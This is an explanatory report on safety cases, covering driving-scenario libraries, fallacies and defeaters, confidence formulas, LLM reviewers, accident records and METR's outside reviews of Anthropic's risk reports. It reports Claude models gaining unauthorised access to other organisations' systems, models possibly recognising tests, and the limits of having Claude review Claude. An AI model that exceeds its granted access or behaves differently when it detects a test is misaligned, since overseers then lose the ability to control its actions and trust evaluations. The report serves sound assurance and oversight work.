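For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries, about how they decide when a scenario library is good enough. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient. They described a mixture of requirements set in advance, coverage figures, mileage targets and experience, and two mentioned limits on time and resources. Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers, so other companies may have better methods. Still, if a standard method existed, at least one of the nine would probably have mentioned it.

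The published methods don't give these engineers a stopping rule. To use the urn calculation, they must decide how rare a scenario type has to be for its absence to be acceptable. The clustering test requires the same decision, and they must also supply the number of types. The Wasserstein comparison gives no threshold for judging whether a distance of 13 metres is small enough. The Virginia Tech test produces a figure that a regulator could set a limit on, but its uncertainty interval is too wide to distinguish a system twice as safe as human drivers from one that is only as safe.

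Two of the engineers said they keep collecting road data until the system's behaviour over the accumulated mileage stays consistent with what they expect. The urn calculation could make this rule more precise. The van company could apply it to its library by fixing its list of types, then drawing 3,000 new encounters at random from its logs. If all of them fit the list, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters fall outside it. People would have to check the fit, because software that always picks the nearest type would never find an exception.

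At 15 seconds per encounter, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows the van to meet something unfamiliar about every four hours. That may be good enough if the van then slows down and stops safely, but if it carries on at full speed, the company needs a much lower limit and a correspondingly larger sample. One of the engineers said of safety cases that test results can be arranged into an argument, but that it remains hard to settle what counts as "safe enough".

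## Libraries of safety arguments: how they are built and how they can be checked

A scenario library can show how a driverless car behaved in 10,000 simulated cut-ins. A safety case is a written explanation of why those results show that the car is safe enough for a particular city. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers now publish similar documents. People who write new cases borrow from old ones, so new cases can repeat gaps in the available examples.

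### The parts of a safety case

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, measurement or record, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A case also needs a scope, which specifies the system version and the conditions in which the claim should hold. Suppose the van company writes a small case for its pedestrian detector.

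| Part | The van company's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector will be right on at least 85% of the images it meets in service |
| Scope | The current software and the company's present routes, day and night |
| Evidence | The detector was right on 900 of 1,000 test images, with a margin of error of 1.9 points |
| Argument | The test images resemble the ones the vans' cameras record, so accuracy in service should be at least 88% |

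The claim is false even though the evidence is accurate, because the test set has too few night images and the detector would be right on only 82.5% of images in service. A reviewer who rechecked all 1,000 labels would not find the mistake, because it is in the argument.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or a step in the reasoning. Engineers often write it as a phrase beginning with "unless". Gohar and colleagues give the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that its battery has enough charge for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". For the vans, the defeater is "unless the test set underrepresents night driving". Once somebody has written that down, the company can reweight the score and see that the claim fails. It can also limit the claim to daytime, where the detector was right on 95% of 800 images, and keep the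 detector switched off after dark.

A full case would have many such claims supporting a main claim, for instance that the vans are safe enough with the detector installed. Someone would have to argue that 85% is high enough and that false alarms won't teach drivers to ignore the warnings. Engineers often diagram how the parts of a case connect in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different box shape for each kind of part.

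### What the libraries hold

Complete safety cases are hard to find. When Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for public ones for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), they found eight, from air traffic management, car engineering, commuter rail, electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and radioactive waste storage. Nearly twenty years later, Gohar and colleagues still attributed their small sample to the shortage of public cases.

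Templates are easier to publish because they contain no company's secrets. A template supplies the claims and the links between them, and a developer fills in the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is an inability template, which developers can use to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways an attack could happen, chooses test tasks that stand in for each one, decides how to run the tests, and reports that the model failed them. Those tasks are a curated set, so if nobody thought of a kind of attack, no task will test for it, and the finished case will look just as complete.

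An inability argument also stops holding when models improve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A developer whose model can do this has to argue instead from safeguards or from the model's tendencies.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York present a template that covers the whole system in its setting, not just the AI model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the template addresses safety alongside ethical issues such as privacy and fairness. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (January 2026) offers reusable parts, sorted into types of claim, argument and evidence, that a developer can combine.

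AI developers' risk reports are the newest kind of entry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure as a GSN diagram, though it doesn't look like one. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

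### Who decides what goes in

Anyone can publish a template, but usually only a company or its regulator can release a full safety case. Both have reasons to withhold it, since a detailed case may describe a plant's weak points or a product's design. Drafts that a regulator rejected are even less likely to appear, as are cases for systems that later failed, unless an inquiry publishes them.

This can make the published cases a poor guide to the rest. Suppose companies write 100 safety cases, of which 40 contain a serious error. If they publish 30% of the sound cases and 5% of the flawed ones, the library will have 18 sound cases and two flawed ones. A researcher would find serious errors in 10% of the library, although 40% of all the cases written contain one. A new engineer learning to recognize a bad safety case would have only two examples to study.

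The real publication rates are unknown, so nobody can correct for them by reweighting. A library could at least record who submitted each case, whether a regulator accepted it, and what happened to the system afterwards.

### Two reviewers and three published cases

Greenwell and colleagues wanted to know whether fallacies, or faulty steps in reasoning, are common in real safety cases. From the eight cases they had found, they chose three organised well enough for people without expertise in the field to follow. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. Another argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years. The third was a preliminary safety case for managing all of Europe's airspace as one system.

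Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked every passage whose reasoning seemed faulty, and then agreed on a final list. The table gives their counts. The overlap can be calculated from the other figures.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
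| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers agreed to drop one of Reviewer A's three findings on the waste case. Both had noticed only eight of the remaining 45 fallacies. Even this count overstates their agreement on the aircraft spacing case. Sixteen of the 29 fallacies there were irrelevant reasons, and nearly all of these came from one inference that the case repeats many times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. Each of the other 13 fallacies in that case was found by only one reviewer.

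Kappa would be little help here, because the reviewers marked passages freely instead of judging a fixed list. But the overlap can give a rough idea of how much both of them missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. If the two reviewers found a and b fallacies, with m in common, the estimated total is

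N = a × b / m

For the whole-airspace case, this gives 10 × 8 / 4, or an estimated 20 fallacies in total, so about six escaped both reviewers. The formula assumes they searched independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. Some are surely more obvious than others, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. For aircraft spacing the formula gives about 68, which is probably too high because A deliberately stopped marking the repeated inference.

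Many of the fallacies were simple. The aircraft-spacing case contained four reasons for believing that flight-crew training had a valid design, but three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The argument in the whole-airspace case was that the airspace was safe because each region was, which left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. In the waste case, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues recommended that the case name some of the scenarios the panel had left out and explain why. The maker of a curated image set could follow the same advice.

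The study is good evidence that published safety cases can contain many fallacies, but it doesn't show how common they are in general. A case that outsiders can follow may have had more careful writers, or its mistakes may be easier to see. Two of the three cases were preliminary. For the two airspace cases, the reviewers read only the main diagrams, so some of the evidence they considered missing may have been in the surrounding text. Greenwell and colleagues also stress that they judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, which could be safe even if the arguments for them are bad.

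They then combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to make a checklist of 33. Several entries, such as "unrepresentative sample" and "insufficient sample size", apply directly to test sets. "Oversimplification" covers evidence from a model of a system when nobody has shown that the model matches the system, a common concern with driving simulators. They left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception because they assumed safety cases don't contain any. That assumption may be reasonable for engineers checking their own work, but an outside reviewer shouldn't take it for granted.

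### A catalogue of doubts from ten papers

Faulty reasoning is only one way a safety argument can fail. Gohar and colleagues searched research from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments with defeaters attached. They excluded many papers that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled each defeater by type, then merged the types into seven categories.

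One category of defeaters is logical fallacies. Another is changes in the setting, such as a wind stronger than forecast or a pilot who miscalculates the length of a flight. A third is bad evidence, such as predictions from a machine-learning wind model whose training data included no tall buildings. That defeater would apply almost word for word to the van company's missing night images.

The catalogue is useful as a list of questions to ask, but six arguments are too few to show that the list is complete. Because the researchers excluded cases without defeaters, they can't say how often each type occurs. The catalogue doesn't independently confirm the 2006 study, since Gohar and colleagues adopted many of that study's names for fallacies. They tried the finished categories on a safety case they were writing themselves, for software that decides whether a drone may take off. A better test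 would be to have engineers who had no part in the list apply it to a safety case for a different kind of system. If they found many doubts that fitted none of the seven categories, the list would need more categories.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator reviewing a long safety case might want a single figure for how far to trust its main claim, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Usually an assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings step by step up to the main claim. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods. The researchers who proposed them had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for counterexamples and found that the methods could also give unbelievable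 answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system until the methods have been tested much better.

A formula that averages confidence across sub-claims can give a misleading result. If a main claim requires all 20 of its sub-claims to be true, and an assessor is 99% confident in each of 19 but knows that the last is false, the average confidence is 94% even though the main claim is false.

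Multiplying the ratings avoids that mistake but introduces others. If the assessor is 99% confident in each of 20 sub-claims and they are independent, the product is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the sub-claims tend to be true or false together, the right figure could be as high as 99%, and if no two can be false together, it is 80%. The product also depends on how many sub-claims the author divides the case into. An assessor who gives every sub-claim 99% out of habit will get 90% for a case with ten of them and 67% for a case with 40, even if both cases cover the same material.

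Anthropic's August report uses words instead of numbers, but the same difficulty arises. Its third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Two of the four supporting sub-claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion can be stronger than each of its supports, as long as they don't share a weakness. Suppose the odds start even, and each of four lines of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the misalignment is absent. If the lines are independent, they multiply the odds against misalignment by 81, and its chance falls to about 1%. If a single weakness makes all four appear together, they count as one, and the chance falls only to 25%. A model's ability to recognise tests, which the report lists among its limitations, might be such a weakness, because it could affect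 more than one line of evidence.

Confidence scores could be checked the way weather forecasts are, by seeing whether the claims that assessors rate at 90% turn out to be true about nine times in ten. This would work for small claims that somebody can verify later, such as how long a battery lasts, but hardly at all for the main claim that a system is safe.

### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so developers would like software to review them. In *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing GSN cases into formal rules, wrote the rules into prompts, and had four language models review cases. Most of the models did fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the researchers concluded that people still need to refine the results. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so the ranking matters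 less than the finding about the method.

A model can check whether every claim has some support and whether terms are used consistently, but it can't detect from the document that the van company's staff preferred clear daytime pictures. It may also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a case has 300 reasoning steps, ten of them faulty, and the model catches 80% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag eight real faults and 29 false ones. An engineer could measure both rates by planting known faults in a sound case and having the model review it.

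Independence is also a problem when the safety case is about an AI model. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may well catch gaps in the reasoning, but if Claude were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, readers could not rely on its review to warn them.

### Accidents and later incidents

Accident records are the most independent measure available because they don't come from the people who wrote the safety case. Greenwell and colleagues explain that a failure may have been bad luck if the case predicted it and gave it a low probability, but that the case had a gap if nobody had anticipated the failure. Their interest in fallacies came from studying accidents, including an airliner crash to which the failure of a low-altitude warning system contributed.

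In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk. Without the deaths and the inquiry, the public would probably never have learned how weak the case was.

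An accident-free record is weak evidence that a single system is as safe as its safety case claims. Suppose the case claims no more than one serious accident per million hours, and the system runs for 50,000 hours. Even if the system were ten times as dangerous as claimed, it would have a 61% chance of no serious accident in that time. Pooling the records of all the systems in a library gives a stronger test. Over a combined five million hours, 100 such systems would be expected to have about five serious accidents or fewer if the claims were true, and more than 25 if half the systems were ten times as dangerous as claimed. A total that high would discredit the library as a whole, although it might not show which cases were wrong.

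The record is also incomplete, as it is for skin lesions that nobody biopsied. A system never goes into service if a regulator rejects its safety case, so accident records can show mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections.

Smaller incidents happen more often than disasters and can test particular steps in a safety argument. The August report disclosed one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic uses software filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but these filters did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. This doesn't show that any contractor did harm. But a safety argument written in those months that assumed the filters covered every chat would have had a false premise, and a reader could not have known.

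Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In each of these incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The search missed a group of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August 2026 while gathering material for outside evaluators, and found a fourth incident among them.

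Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Its breadth is reassuring, but the result is weaker evidence that the search can reliably spot an incident. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

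### Outside reviewers and how independent they are

Nobody can test an argument about catastrophic risk by waiting for a catastrophe, so the main check on AI developers' reports is outside review. Most published reviews of Anthropic's reports come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Later reviews had quite different terms, which affects how much readers can rely on each review.

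In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented and changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

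Two further documents followed in November. The reviewers had far more material for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk that AI will speed up its own development.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
| What METR saw | The internal report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
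| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information |
| Overall finding | Doubts about the method, but the risk is low | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

More access did not make the evidence easier for the public to check. METR published its conclusions freely in the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of material that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

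A veto causes a different problem, even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed to appear, so they can't learn from a published review's "no redactions" statement whether other reviews were vetoed. In the October case, the reviewers' account of the terms gives good reason to believe that the veto didn't soften the result. But it can't show what happened to any unpublished reviews, or whether reviewers write more gently when they know the company can stop them.

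Anthropic has since changed the terms. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues released their October review under the old terms because they had started before the new ones applied.

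Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), a blogger, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls well short of the independence the law would require of an accountant. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It recently received $10 million through a programme funded by an organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access to its models at any time.

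METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The objections to METR as a check are more convincing when it agrees with Anthropic, because people who share friends, training and assumptions may overlook the same danger. A second review by people from another field, such as nuclear safety or insurance, would probably be more informative than one from the same circle.

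Other arrangements may solve one problem but create another. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture has far more staff than METR and doesn't depend on AI companies' goodwill to survive, but it has a commercial reason to keep the partnership going. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A public body that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers would remove much of this conflict of interest. It would also need a legal right of access, because companies could otherwise make the evaluators leave.

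### Whether safety cases and templates help

The argument for safety cases is that critics can identify the numbered claim they doubt and ask for better evidence, which they can't do with a bare statement that a model is safe. Outside review has already led to revisions. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was weak in several places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. Anthropic likewise revised the February report on automated research, for which METR published both an original and an updated review.

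Templates can also keep people from repeating old mistakes. A developer who has never thought about calibration will have to do so if the template includes a question about it. The benefit is modest, but most of the fallacies in the 2006 study were ordinary slips that a good checklist might have prevented.

Critics reply that the author of a safety case starts from the conclusion and looks for support. Gohar and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can affect even the search for defeaters, because that search depends on the analysts' judgement and imagination. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, and writing a long document did not change their minds. Such a safety case can do harm, because managers may stop worrying about a hazard that it records as dealt with.

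Habli and colleagues object to narrow safety cases. They want a case to cover the people and procedures around a model, because testing what the model can do gives little evidence about a hospital where tired staff act on its advice. The March 2026 paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related criticism, arguing that AI alignment researchers' safety cases have serious limitations by the standards of established safety engineering. It reworks earlier sketches of such cases to show how older methods could improve them.

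Developers could answer that engineers have had decades to learn how aircraft fail, while AI systems change every few months. A safety case for the whole system takes longer to write than a narrow one and may be out of date by the time it is finished. This is a fair reason to begin with a narrow claim, as long as the case is used to support only that claim. For example, an inability argument about cyberattacks should not reassure anyone about the advice a system gives in hospitals.

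A mistake in a template can spread to every safety case built on it. If 30 companies use a template that omits a hazard, all 30 safety cases could omit it, and comparing them would not reveal the gap. A library should therefore record which template each case came from, so that readers don't treat cases built on the same template as independent evidence.

Neither side has evidence on whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them, which would settle the argument. The comparison is difficult because regulators tend to demand safety cases for the most dangerous systems. In a smaller, easier experiment, researchers could plant faults in the evidence for a system, give one group of reviewers the raw evidence and another group the same evidence arranged as a safety case, and count how many faults each group found. Draft safety cases and their corrected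 versions would make good material because the faults in the drafts are real.
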